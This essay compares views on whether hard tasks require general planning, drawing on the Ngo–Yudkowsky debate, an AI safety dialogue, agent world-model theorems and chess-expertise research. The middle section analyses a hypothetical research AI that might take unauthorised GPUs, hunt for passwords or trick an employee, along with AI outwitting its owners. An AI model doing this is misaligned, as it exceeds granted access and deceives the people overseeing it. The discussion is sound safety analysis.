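This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a system is safe because it only answers questions, but it doesn't show that every hard problem is dangerous. A chess program steers relentlessly towards checkmate, yet it harms nobody because its moves affect only the board. A program that picks molecules by how well they bind to a protein might pick a poisonous one, but it has no way to bribe someone. The danger depends heavily on which plans the system can consider, and an open-ended request like "cure cancer" allows almost any plan.

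### Where the line falls

The argument about cancer must depend on some unstated fact about the task, because the same wording is more convincing for some tasks than for others. It fails if "cure cancer" is replaced with "beat a grandmaster at chess", since chess programs do that without hurting anyone, and it probably fails for writing a great poem too. With "take over the galaxy", it looks very convincing. Ngo asked Yudkowsky what separates human-level chess players from human-level colonisers of galaxies. Yudkowsky said there was no simple answer, but that part of the difference was the ability to learn new domains.

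One suggestion is that tasks become dangerous when they are both difficult and closely connected to the world. Chess and the Riemann hypothesis are isolated from the world, but a company selling a product in a crowded market has to outwit its competitors, and a system that can do that may not be far from outwitting its owners. This doesn't explain, however, why the danger should start at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level.

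People can be sure that some tasks lie above the threshold without knowing exactly where it is, but anyone hoping to use AI safely needs to know whether the useful tasks lie below it. Yudkowsky's answers place it only within a wide range. He thought that an AI system trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world if its general intelligence were at the level of a "village idiot", and he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. In comments on the conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn asked at what point an AI becomes able to improve itself without limit. Yudkowsky was confident that a system well above the mathematician John von Neumann would be past that point, and he was less confident the further the system was below that level.

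### What would count against the argument

On 14 September, Ngo complained that the theory behind this view hadn't made any successful new predictions. Yudkowsky replied that it makes ordinary ones all the time, such as that people want some things more than others, and that someone who wants money will look for a way around a rule that stops them making it. Ngo thought these examples were too easy, because people tend to overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection and humans are the only two major known examples of general optimisers, so people have to reason from what they know about those.

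Yudkowsky is right that known facts can support a theory. But the facts he cites, that people have preferences and act on them, support a part of the theory that Ngo wasn't disputing. They provide almost no evidence about whether a system trained to design molecules will learn to plan around humans.

This view may also be unfalsifiable. Yudkowsky remarked that the tasks AI can do surprisingly early turn out to need surprisingly shallow thought. If we can learn how deep a task is only by seeing what solves it, no narrow system's success could count against his claim that deep tasks need general ability. He admitted that it is hard to tell in advance which tasks these will be. In 2014, a person guessing the next big surprise might well have picked self-driving cars over Go.

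Yudkowsky said he would be very surprised if AI found it harder to keep up with the frontier of human mathematics than to develop nanotechnology. He would be about equally surprised if a system could build nanotechnology by thinking trillions of thoughts too shallow to notice humans. Ngo argued that it would be an odd coincidence if narrow AI's limits in science fell in the small gap between a village idiot and Einstein. Yudkowsky replied that he suspected they fell below the village idiot's level, which Ngo called a strong prediction.

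Yudkowsky also imagined people finding a way, within five years, to get correct science papers out of shallow systems. He couldn't rule it out, but thought it would be a real surprise, and he would first ask whether the system's shallow patterns had added up to something deep. He also said that a period in which AI systems were very capable but not yet dangerous planners was "allowed", so a few years of this wouldn't refute him.

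A good test must measure generality separately from success at the task. The clearest evidence against Yudkowsky's view would be a system that invents a new branch of engineering from a small number of expensive experiments, yet plans badly in unrelated fields even when people give it the information and tools it needs. Evidence for his view would be a system that trained only on mathematics and became much better at running projects or persuading people.

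## The view that planning is learned but tied to its domain

On a third view, most strong systems will plan using models, subgoals and habits that they learned in one domain, few of which work anywhere else. A chess program, for example, plans by searching through moves, but it can't plan a holiday. Someone who holds this view can agree with Yudkowsky that hard problems take planning, and with Ngo that a system could be superhuman at one of them and still be no threat outside it.

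The AI safety researchers Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott debate this view in their dialogue *Context-dependent consequentialism*. They use "consequentialism" in Yudkowsky's sense, roughly goal-directedness. Their main example is an AI system that spends six months on a machine-learning research project and runs short of computing power. It finds GPUs on a server it has no permission to use. It could ask someone for access, search for passwords, or trick an employee into revealing one.

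MacDermott and Gillen both think the project takes planning, because the system has to set objectives, break them into smaller ones and revise them when experiments fail. MacDermott thinks a system could do all this very well and never try to take the GPUs, because the idea wouldn't come up. The system would have learned to combine the methods that researchers use, and breaking into servers isn't one of them. Gillen at first took him to mean a system with a built-in rule against certain strategies, which would think of taking the GPUs and decide not to.

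### From memorised plans to plans made on the spot

Gillen describes a spectrum of programs, from those that repeat a memorised sequence of actions to those that work out each action as needed by reasoning backwards from a target outcome. Programs in between store patterns that many plans have in common, and more abstract patterns work in a wider range of situations. In the counter game, the table of moves is close to the memorising end. "Leave a multiple of 4" is a little further along, since it also works for piles that aren't in the table.

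MacDermott accepts the spectrum but doubts that every part of a system has to be at the same point on it. A system might choose chess moves by search but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard. He also distinguishes how much a system knows from how much of that knowledge it uses to plan. A system could understand exactly how to take over the GPUs without ever using that knowledge in a plan. The view can therefore apply to chatbots, even though they know something about nearly everything and so are hardly narrow.

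He suggests how training might produce such a system. Developers start with a model that has broad knowledge but can't run a project, and train it on machine-learning research until it can. It picks up some strategies they don't like, and they catch only some of these. The resulting system is very useful and sometimes misbehaves, but it never starts searching all its knowledge for ways to reach its goal.

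This view rests on MacDermott's expectation that AI systems in general will improve as chess programs do. A chess program with excellent learned evaluations will beat one with a crude formula, even if both search in the same way, because it has better stored knowledge. MacDermott expects that as other systems get stronger, they will amortise more of the work and their stored habits will fit together better. Their behaviour would then look more purposeful, even though they may search no more than before.

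### Why learned planning might spread

Gillen answers that research is an unusual domain, because researchers constantly discover that they don't know something, find it out, and use it to plan the next step. A system that trains on thousands of projects will practise this in thousands of forms. It would be strange if it could look up missing facts in a library but couldn't draw on what it already knew about servers. In Gillen's view, widening the range of things one can plan with is itself a common step in planning.

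This argument is good for research but poor for chess. A chess program never has to detect that it lacks some knowledge and search for it, so its training doesn't reward widening its domain.

Gillen also thinks stored habits help least when something new gets in the way. Language models at the time, given an easy variant of a well-known riddle, would often try to give the familiar answer. He calls the missing ability "robust planning", planning that still works when completely new obstacles appear. If written step-by-step reasoning gave language models this ability, he says, the reasoning would be a separate algorithm running on top of the model, and people couldn't use what they know about the model to predict how far it would generalise.

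Gillen's central claim is that any really new six-month project has more than ten parts that differ more from the training data than the route to the GPUs does, so a system that can handle those parts should be able to handle that route too. MacDermott had no immediate refutation, though neither of them could say how to measure the difference. But MacDermott had already said he would rather discuss what the system tends to do than what it is able to do, and Gillen's comparison is much better evidence of ability than of tendency. Most human researchers, for example, never try to steal computing time, though they could probably work out how.

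MacDermott's best counterexample is that some language models can name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. If a model can recall a fact from only one direction, its planning will depend on how a problem is presented. Gillen agreed that particular facts can be hard to retrieve, but he thought the methods for finding them, such as thinking of a hundred related things, would work for almost any kind of fact.

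They also disagreed about whether a learned limit would last. Suppose developers train a system to do research in the style of one scientist. MacDermott expects this to change which strategies the system considers, so that it overlooks some good ones without aiming to avoid them. Gillen expects a capable system to notice, after months of work, that it rarely has certain kinds of ideas, and to practise having them. He thinks the style would be more likely to last if it were part of the system's goal.

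In the comments on *Context-dependent consequentialism*, one reader hoped for a "sweet spot" in which a system reflects enough to be useful but not enough to question its own limits. Gillen thought this unlikely, because difficult work occasionally involves failing and rethinking one's strategy. The reader answered that a system could rethink its experiments without rethinking anything at a higher level. That seems possible, but the limit would have to hold through months of work on a problem, even if the limit might be making that problem harder.

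### Reading a model off an agent's choices

The dialogue leaves open how much a planner has to know about its domain. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that can reach enough different goals in an environment must have learned how that environment works, whatever its design or training.

The environment has a finite number of states. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. These probabilities never change, the agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. A world model is an estimate $\hat P$ of all these probabilities. It has the same role as the model $m(s,a)$ in the definition of planning, but allows outcomes to be uncertain.

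A goal is a sequence of subgoals to reach in order, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal $\psi$ of depth $n$ or less, the chance that its policy $\pi$ succeeds must be at least a fixed fraction of the best chance any policy could have:

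$$\Pr(\psi \mid \pi) \ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} \Pr(\psi \mid \pi').$$

Under this regret bound, an agent with $\delta$ at 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time at a goal that the best policy reaches 80% of the time.

The proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices between pairs of incompatible goals. Suppose one of the robot's repairs works 30% of the time. An experimenter tells the robot to try the repair 50 times. If it moves left first, it achieves its goal when at most $r$ attempts succeed. If it moves right first, it achieves its goal when more than $r$ succeed. The robot can't change the odds, so the best it can do is pick the more likely outcome. When $r$ is 14, right is better, with a 55% chance. When $r$ is 15, left is better, with a 57% chance.

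The experimenter raises $r$ from zero, one step at a time, and a perfect robot switches from right to left when $r$ reaches 15. It would switch there only if the repair worked between about 29% and 31% of the time, so the experimenter learns the probability without seeing a repair. A less reliable robot gives a less precise result. With $\delta$ at 0.3, it may choose wrongly when the two sides are close, so it may first move left at 14, 15 or 16.

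Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives a complete model, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Each attempt uses two subgoals and the first move uses one, so 50 attempts make a goal of depth 101. For an outcome that happens half the time, the bound gives these errors:

| Goal depth | Agent as good as the best policy (δ = 0) | Half as good (δ = 0.5) | A tenth as good (δ = 0.9) |
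|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.07 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.022 |

An error bound above 0.5 is useless, because a guess of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. Making the model ten times as accurate requires goals about a hundred times as deep. Greater depth can also make up for unreliability. An agent a tenth as good as the best policy at depth 1,001 gets the same guarantee as a perfect agent at depth 101.

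The guarantee is weak for rare events. If something happens 1% of the time, the error bound for a perfect agent at depth 101 is 1.4 percentage points. On these test goals, an agent that thought the event impossible would choose just as well, which is a serious gap if the event is an accident.

### What the theorem leaves open

The conference version is titled *General agents need world models*, but "contain" is more accurate than "need", because Richens and colleagues prove that the information is present in the agent's policy and say explicitly that this doesn't show the agent uses it to plan. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and observe only part of their environment. He points out that an agent can pass the tests in his proof by choosing the right first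 move and then moving at random, because the goals have no deadline. The tests therefore measure whether the agent can judge odds, but hardly measure whether it can find a route to a goal.

Richens and colleagues prove that there is no guarantee for agents that care only about the next step. Even if such an agent is perfect, its choices may reveal nothing about the size of any probability. Someone choosing between two keys only needs to know which is more likely to open the door, whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 9% and 8%. This fits only loosely with Barak and Edelman's hope that short-term training produces limited systems, because an agent can know much more than its choices reveal.

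A specialist with a single long-term goal falls in between. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much the best policy for one reward reveals about an environment, assuming all possible environments are equally likely beforehand. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5<sup>20</sup> policies that pick one action per state, and each is best in an equal share of environments. Learning which one is best therefore gives $20 \log_2 5$, or about 46, bits of information about the environment. A full model of the same environment has 1,900 independent probabilities, so a perfect specialist may contain only a tiny part of that model.

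Real agents do well at some goals and fail at others, which violates the theorem's assumption. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model of the environment from these agents, with an average error that fell roughly with the square root of the goal depth. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a version for agents that do well only on average. His bound on the model's error includes a term that doesn't shrink with depth, so if an agent falls 4% short of the best policy on average, the bound never drops below 4 percentage points. He also notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must learn distinctions its goals never test.

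Training data can leave similar gaps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Vafa and colleagues (2024) in which one network learned the board game Othello from random games and another learned it from human championship games. Only the network trained on random games passed tests of whether its model of the game was coherent. Champions probably avoid most of the positions that random players reach, so their games show less of how the rules work. If so, training on expert data can make a system's model narrower.

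In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that every realistic agent is a specialist, because small failures add up over a long goal. They therefore guarantee accuracy only for the transitions an agent handles well. For those transitions, their error bound at depth 100 is 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 from the formula of Richens and colleagues. But identifying those transitions requires knowing the true probabilities or having good estimates of them.

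They also tested an agent in a maze with 625 positions. They put a key and a door where the agent's model was accurate, and a pen and paper where it wasn't. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by nearly the shortest route. When it had to write on the paper, it often went round in circles.

The agent's knowledge was patchy, but its planning was not tied to its domain. It used the same standard route-finding algorithm for both tasks, so a better map would have been enough to fix the second one. MacDermott means a system whose planning consists of habits that don't carry over. The difference matters for safety because a system with a planner that works across domains may become dangerous as soon as it learns about a new one.

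The theorem also doesn't cover other environments. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent which copes with enough changes to its environment must have learned what causes what, and Richens and colleagues show that coping with such changes takes more knowledge than reaching new goals in a fixed environment. For example, an agent could heat a room very well without knowing whether the temperature moves the thermometer or the thermometer moves the temperature. But it could go wrong if someone held a match to the thermometer, which would raise the reading without warming the room.

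Planning that is tied to a domain is less reassuring when the domain is broad. A model of a chessboard doesn't help a system plan around people. But a research system's environment contains websites, colleagues and servers. If the system can reach many goals there that take many steps, it must have learned a good deal about them, and staying in its domain may not limit it much.

### Where the three views part

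The three views disagree about whether expertise comes from domain knowledge or general ability. If narrow skill doesn't require general ability, nearly all of experts' advantage should come from knowledge of their field. If hard problems need general problem-solving, general ability should matter more as problems become harder and less familiar, and people who excel at the hardest ones should do well in other fields too. If planning is tied to its domain, experts do plan, but knowing which subgoals are worth setting is part of knowing the field, so they should plan little better than anyone else outside it.

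The three views also differ on experts' look-ahead. Chess masters certainly look ahead, but this could be a general skill or one that works only with familiar positions. People who think narrow skill doesn't require general planning ability would expect masters to find moves mostly by recognition and use look-ahead to check them. Yudkowsky's view suggests that look-ahead in chess uses the same mechanisms as planning a career, so people who are good at one should tend to be good at the other. If planning is learned but tied to its domain, masters should look much further ahead than beginners in ordinary positions and lose much of that advantage in positions that make no sense.

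AI systems provide a more direct test of whether training can put planning into a policy that runs no search. The first view predicts that it can, even at a superhuman level. Yudkowsky would expect this to work for shallow tasks, but he would expect a network without built-in search to either fall short on deep ones or have learned something like search internally. MacDermott's view also allows for internal look-ahead, which researchers have found in chess networks, but predicts that it will break down on problems unlike those in training.

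The most important disagreement for safety is whether a system trained on a narrow task will stay narrow as its performance rises. It should if skill can exist without general problem-solving ability, but if hard problems require that ability, the system's other abilities should improve too, especially when the task is as open-ended as engineering or research. The domain-bound view predicts that skill will transfer to new goals and similar tasks within the domain but drop sharply beyond it. Gillen's argument suggests that where the drop occurs will depend on how often the system had to learn something new during training.

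## How expert memory works

In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. Masters found better moves than weaker players, but de Groot saw no large difference in how many moves they considered or how far they looked ahead, a finding later researchers have disputed. He did find a difference in memory. After seeing a position for five seconds or less, his masters and grandmasters could usually put 23 or 24 of its 25 pieces back on the right squares.

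Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the experiment with a master, a good club player and a beginner. They showed the players each position for five seconds, using positions from about the 21st move of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board. The master replaced about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon shuffled the pieces at random, the master had no advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions.

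The master probably fell short of de Groot's players because some positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces, and he complained that he couldn't get the sense of them. With nine calmer positions from a book of chess puzzles, he scored 81%, the club player 49% and the beginner 33%. The master had seen four of the nine before, but he recalled those only slightly better than the other five (83% against 79%), so he wasn't relying on his memory of particular games.

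Most people can hold only about seven unrelated items in short-term memory. Chase and Simon proposed that chess masters have the same limit but remember bigger units, called chunks. A chunk is a pattern that a person has stored in long-term memory and recognises as one unit. A master who holds five chunks of four or five pieces each can remember 20 pieces or more. A shuffled board contains few familiar patterns, so a master has to remember nearly every piece separately.

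To find out where one chunk ended and the next began, Chase and Simon filmed the players copying a position that stayed in view. Pieces that a player placed after a single glance usually followed each other within two seconds. In the memory test, players also placed pieces in quick bursts separated by longer pauses. Pieces in the same burst were often neighbours of the same colour, with one defending the other. Pieces placed on either side of a pause had such connections at a rate much closer to chance.

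Some of this chunking has little to do with chess. In *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015) tested 25 rated players and 25 people who couldn't correctly say how a knight or a pawn moves. The non-players' chunks contained about as many connections between pieces as the players' did, since anyone can see a row of pawns as one thing. But the players' largest chunks averaged 4.6 pieces, against 2.6 for the non-players. Across all chunks of two or more pieces, the players' chunks also had about twice as many attacks and defences between successive pieces.

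### From pattern to move

The theory also has to explain how chunks help someone play, since remembering a board isn't enough to win games. In *Some Shortcomings of Long-Term Working Memory*, Gobet (2000) describes a player sorting a group of pieces through a branching series of tests, such as which piece stands on which square, until it matches a stored pattern. The player then recalls knowledge linked to that pattern, such as a plausible move, a plan, or a judgement about that part of the board, and can look ahead to check the suggestion.

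For example, Black's king often ends up on the square g8, behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7. Where a beginner sees four separate pieces, an experienced player sees a king that can't get off the back row, and immediately thinks of giving check there with a rook. The player still has to work out whether Black can capture the rook or block the check, but doesn't have to consider thirty other moves first.

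A chunk is a little like an entry in the table of moves for the counter game, but it covers only part of a position, so it can apply to many positions. This could be how stored knowledge works in chess, which has far too many positions for Shannon's dictionary. But several chunks on the same board may suggest different moves, and possibly none will suggest the right one.

### Fifty thousand patterns

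Researchers often say that a chess master knows about 50,000 patterns, roughly the number of words an educated adult knows. The estimate goes back to 1973, when Simon and Gilmartin wrote a program that learned chess patterns and used them to recall positions. They estimated that the program would need 10,000 to 100,000 patterns to match a master. Simon and Chase thought mastery took about 10,000 hours of practice, so a master would have to learn about five patterns an hour.

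The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that the number of stored patterns could be much smaller. A player might store one pattern for both White and Black, which would halve the total, and might recognise the same arrangement anywhere on the board. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, tested this with mirror images. Reflecting a position from left to right keeps every attack and defence but moves the pieces to less familiar squares. If chunks recorded only how pieces relate, the reflection would not affect recall.

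Gobet and Simon first tested a program that had learned up to 70,000 patterns from grandmasters' games, each tied to particular squares. On average, the program recalled 65% of the pieces in normal positions and 53% in positions reflected from left to right. Reflection also worsened recall in the 25 human players they tested. This is good evidence that players' chunks include locations, at least in part.

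It is weaker evidence about Holding's other suggestion. Swapping White's and Black's sides lowered the program's score by only about two percentage points, even though the program stored separate patterns for each colour. So a small effect in humans wouldn't show whether they store one pattern for both colours or a separate one for each.

Recall is also a poor way to estimate how many patterns an expert knows. The program's score rose with the logarithm of the number of patterns it stored, so going from 25,000 to 50,000 helped only about as much as going from 2,500 to 5,000. The figure of 50,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and Gobet and Simon describe the original figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

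### Eighty digits

Chess masters might have had unusual memories before they took up chess. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980) avoided this problem in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* by training someone with an ordinary memory. Steve Faloon, the third author, was a psychology undergraduate and a keen runner. In more than 230 hours of practice, he increased his digit span, the number of digits he could repeat in order after hearing them once, from 7 to 79.

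In Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, Ericsson describes reading out one digit per second and making the list longer whenever Faloon repeated it correctly. After four sessions, Faloon said he seemed to have a limit of eight or nine digits, but in the fifth he repeated 11.

The subject studied in *Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) began to treat groups of digits as running times. He remembered 3492, for example, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he added ages and dates for digits that couldn't be times, so that 896 was a very old man of 89.6 and 1943 was near the end of the Second World War. After 100 sessions he could code 95% of the sequences he heard in these ways. Chase and Ericsson wrote a program with a few simple rules that correctly predicted his choice of code 85% to 95% of the time.

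Before he started coding digits as ages too, they tested whether the codes mattered by giving him digits that he couldn't turn into running times. His average span fell by 20%. In the first part of the session, when the lists grew steadily longer until he made a mistake, it fell almost to its original level. A few days later they used only digits that made good running times, and his span rose from about 15 to 19.5.

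Codes alone can't explain a span of 80 digits. Even seven groups of four digits would make only 28, and Faloon had trouble keeping more than three or four groups in order. He solved this by combining the groups into larger groups, and later those into still larger ones, so that every group had its own place. Chase and Ericsson call this a retrieval structure. They compare it to the old trick of imagining each item in a different room of your house, then walking through the rooms in your mind to collect them. When they read him one group and asked for the one before or after it, he took 4.4 seconds on average if both belonged to the same larger group and 10.1 seconds if they didn't.

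After their subject had practiced with digits for three months, Chase and Ericsson tested him with consonants, and his span was about six. They also doubted that his short-term memory for digits had grown, because he never tried to hold more than six at a time just by repeating them to himself.

### Templates and long-term working memory

Simple chunking has trouble explaining some of what chess masters can do. If they keep only a few labels for chunks in short-term memory, doing another task between seeing a position and recalling it should make them forget most of it. Neil Charness found in 1976 that the intervening task made little difference. In *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, Gobet and Simon add that masters can recall several boards seen one after another. Five chunks might be enough for one board, but they would leave no room in short-term memory for the next. Masters must be storing some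 of the information in long-term memory, and faster than the theory allowed, which was about eight seconds to learn a new chunk.

Gobet and Simon's solution was to add templates. In *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory*, Delaney (2018) describes a template as a pattern of perhaps 12 pieces with slots for the parts that vary. A slot can hold a piece, a square or a smaller chunk. A master who knows a common opening already has most of the position in long-term memory and only has to fill in what is different. In *Expert Chess Memory*, Gobet and Simon confirmed the two-second gap between chunks but found that masters used much larger chunks than the master in the 1973 study, which fits the idea of templates.

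Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed a different solution in 1995, which they called long-term working memory. They argued that many experts, much like Faloon, learn with practice to store information quickly in long-term memory, along with cues they can later recall to retrieve it. The information is then almost as easy to use as information in short-term memory. For chess, they suggested a retrieval structure based on the 64 squares of the board.

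Shuffled boards are a good test of that suggestion, because they have the same squares as real ones. Masters remember them slightly better than weaker players do, contrary to what Chase and Simon found. Gobet and Simon (1996) collected 13 experiments in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*. The strongest group remembered more than the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's own experiment, which had only one player at each level. Players rated 400 Elo points higher remembered about one more piece on a shuffled board and about five more on a real one.

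Chunking can explain an advantage of this size. Someone who knows more patterns is more likely to find one on a shuffled board by chance, and the recall program improved on shuffled boards in this way as it learned. Masters may also know the board itself better, including which squares are a knight's move apart.

The advantage is much too small for a structure based on squares. Gobet points out that masters recall only about 5.5 of 25 shuffled pieces after a brief look, and no more than 70% after a minute. With real positions, they also have only a fifth of a second per piece, while Faloon had a second for each digit. Ericsson and Kintsch could say that masters store patterns in the structure instead of single pieces, but then the patterns would explain most of their recall. I think Gobet is right about chess, though his argument doesn't affect the digit study, where the evidence for a retrieval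 structure is strong. Delaney agrees that the predictions of long-term working memory are sometimes vague, and suggests that researchers may need both theories or a new one.

### A better memory for one thing

Faloon's case proves that an exceptional ability can rest on knowledge of one domain, without a larger general memory. He began with an average span, and it stayed average for letters. Others show the same pattern. Hu, Ericsson and colleagues, in *Superior Self-Paced Memorization of Digits in Spite of a Normal Digit Span*, studied Chao Lu, who set a world record by memorising 67,890 decimals of pi. Gobet and Simon also cite tests from 1927 in which top chess masters did better than other people when the material involved chess, and no better when it didn't. (One strong player in a 1972 study was also a memory expert, so the two can go together.)

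This fits the view that narrow skill can exist without general ability. But it is far from showing that hard problems don't need general problem-solving, because repeating digits isn't really a hard problem in Yudkowsky's sense.

Good memory for a domain also doesn't make someone skilled in it. Delaney describes a 1990 study in which Ericsson and Harris spent 50 hours teaching a woman with no chess experience to memorise positions. The training helped her put pieces back on the board but not play the game. In the study by Gong and colleagues, the size of a rated player's largest chunk explained only about 22% of the variation in ratings. Norman (2005) reports in *Research in clinical reasoning* that recall has mostly failed to distinguish experts from novices in medicine. Good recall may be largely a by-product of years spent thinking about chess positions. Ericsson and Kintsch argue that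 players have to anticipate how they will use what they see, so planning may affect what they remember.

Faloon also had to invent his method. When Chase and Ericsson gave him digits that couldn't be running times, he turned 564 into a mile in 6:04 and made a mental note that he had converted it. Halfway through the same session, he began splitting 13 digits into groups of 1, 3, 3, 3 and 3, because that gave him more running times than the 3, 3, 3 and 4 that Chase and Ericsson expected. Months into the training, when he couldn't keep five groups in order, he tried using the middle one as a peg. That failed, and 13 sessions later he added another level of grouping.

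Some of this may have been trial and error, but it also looks like planning. He worked out what was holding him back and thought of different ways around it, in a task nobody had taught him to do. Another student, who never found such a system, hardly improved and gave up after a couple of weeks.

Using the method may take much less planning than inventing it. Chase and Ericsson taught Faloon's system to a second long-distance runner, who after about 75 hours was slightly ahead of where Faloon had been at that stage. This somewhat supports Drexler's point that learning and competence can be separated, although the second runner still had general abilities and could understand and adapt the instructions.

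General abilities can also help an expert apply a narrow skill to new material. Delaney mentions Rajan, a memory expert who had trained on digits and then had to memorise lists of symbols such as @ and #. He practised translating the symbols into digits, and after eight sessions he could remember 26 symbols. The program that predicted Faloon's codes couldn't have done this, because it had rules for turning digits into running times but no way to invent new rules.

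## Recognition and look-ahead in human chess players

A chess player can find a good move by recognising a familiar pattern or by working out what each move would lead to. Strong players do both, and psychologists have long disagreed about which contributes more to their skill. If recognition contributes more, chess is an example of great skill with little planning at the board. If look-ahead contributes more, masters might be good planners in general, or good only at planning chess moves.

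### How far masters look

De Groot found that the best players looked hardly any further ahead than weaker ones, but the weaker players he tested were still very good. According to *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011), Holding objected that de Groot had mostly compared grandmasters with candidate masters, who are about 600 Elo points above the average player. Holding also thought that de Groot had tested too few people to detect a moderate difference. Charness tested weaker players in 1981 and found that average search depth grew by about half a move for every 200 rating points, counting each side's moves separately.

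In *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, Gobet (1998) repeated de Groot's experiment with 48 Swiss players, 12 at each of four skill levels. Each player thought aloud for up to 30 minutes about one of de Groot's positions.

| Level (average rating) | First moves considered | Positions examined | Average depth in moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masters (2317) | 3.2 | 58 | 5.0 |
| Experts (2101) | 4.8 | 58 | 4.6 |
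| Class A (1903) | 6.5 | 57 | 3.7 |
| Class B (1699) | 4.8 | 34 | 2.9 |

The masters did look further ahead on average, but they examined no more positions than players 400 points below them and considered half as many first moves. The longest line, 23 moves, came from a class A player. Gobet suspects that he kept going because he couldn't judge the positions until they became very simple. After Gobet adjusted for differences in search, a player's rating still explained 18% of the variation in the quality of the chosen move, down from 29%, which leaves a good deal for recognition to explain.

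But Gobet used only one position, and a master can see that White is winning there by looking at most nine moves ahead. Campitelli and Gobet (2004), in *Adaptive expert decision making*, chose much more complicated positions. Stronger players searched much deeper in these, and measures of strong masters' search were sometimes ten times as high as in earlier studies. One grandmaster looked up to 40 moves ahead, 20 for each side.

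Connors, Burns and Campitelli (2011), in *Expertise in complex decision making*, tested 22 players on two positions. Grandmasters and international masters searched faster than weaker players, but the researchers still thought the results supported de Groot's overall conclusions. In a 1990 study by Pertti Saariluoma, a grandmaster and an international master searched less than ordinary masters, examining an average of 23 positions compared with 52.

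Gobet's explanation is that improving players first learn patterns that suggest moves, which lets them search faster and deeper, and later learn to judge more positions at sight, so they can stop searching sooner. Saariluoma's result is weak support for this because it includes only two players at the top level. Still, Gobet's account would explain why depth is such a poor measure of skill, since masters look far ahead when a position requires it but often don't need to.

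### Chess against the clock

Another way to separate recognition from look-ahead is to limit the time for looking ahead. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, used results from blitz tournaments, where players have five minutes for the whole game. Players' blitz rankings accounted for 64% to 81% of the variation in their rankings by normal rating. Burns concluded that differences in skill come largely from fast processes such as recognition.

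The argument assumes that blitz leaves almost no time to calculate. Chang and Lane (2016), in *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess*, found that blitz players, especially the stronger ones, save considerable time for a few selected moves. The stronger players also blundered less, and their blunders tended to take deeper calculation to spot. Someone who calculates quickly and accurately will do well at either speed, so a high correlation between performance in blitz and slow chess doesn't show whether recognition is responsible.

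Gobet and Simon studied another form of time pressure, simultaneous play. When Garry Kasparov played several masters or grandmasters at once, he performed like a player rated 2646, compared with 2750 in normal games. They considered this a small loss for someone with so little time per move. Critics replied that it would have dropped the world's best player to about 60th place. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2646 can expect to score about 35 points in 100 games against one rated 2750. Both sides have a point, because the drop was substantial but 2646 is still well above the rating required of a grandmaster.

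Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, also criticise a 1988 experiment in which three masters seemed to play as well in blitz as in slow games, while three weaker players played worse in blitz. A chess expert had rated the moves, but his ratings failed to distinguish the masters from the weaker players even in the slow games, so they were a poor measure of whether the masters played worse in blitz.

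In a more direct test in 2012, Moxley and colleagues gave players five minutes to find the best move in a position while thinking aloud, then compared the first move each player mentioned with the one they finally chose. The final moves were better for both the stronger players (average rating 2194) and the weaker ones (average 1836). Recognition gave the stronger players a good move in easy positions, where they kept their first idea 73% of the time, but they kept it in only 22% of the hard positions.

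Even grandmasters play worse when they have less time to think. Vidulich and Tsang studied 20 grandmasters who had played in both a slow and a blitz tournament in Wijk aan Zee, the Netherlands, in 1998 or 1999, and compared 104 pairs of games between the same opponents. The slow games allowed about three minutes per move and the blitz games 7.5 seconds. A chess program estimated how much worse each move was than the best available move. The average loss rose from 0.20 of a pawn in the slow games to 0.38 in blitz, and 18 of the 20 players did worse in blitz.

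They also studied seven world champions in 11 title matches. When the champions had plenty of time left and chose to move in under a minute, they usually moved well. When they had to move that fast because the clock was running out, they made far worse mistakes. (A quick move isn't always an unplanned one, since players can think while the opponent is deciding.)

All this is strong evidence that the best players plan, but weaker evidence that planning makes them better than other people, because less skilled players also do worse when they have to hurry. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to measure how planning, attention and judgement each change as a person improves.

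### Four in a row

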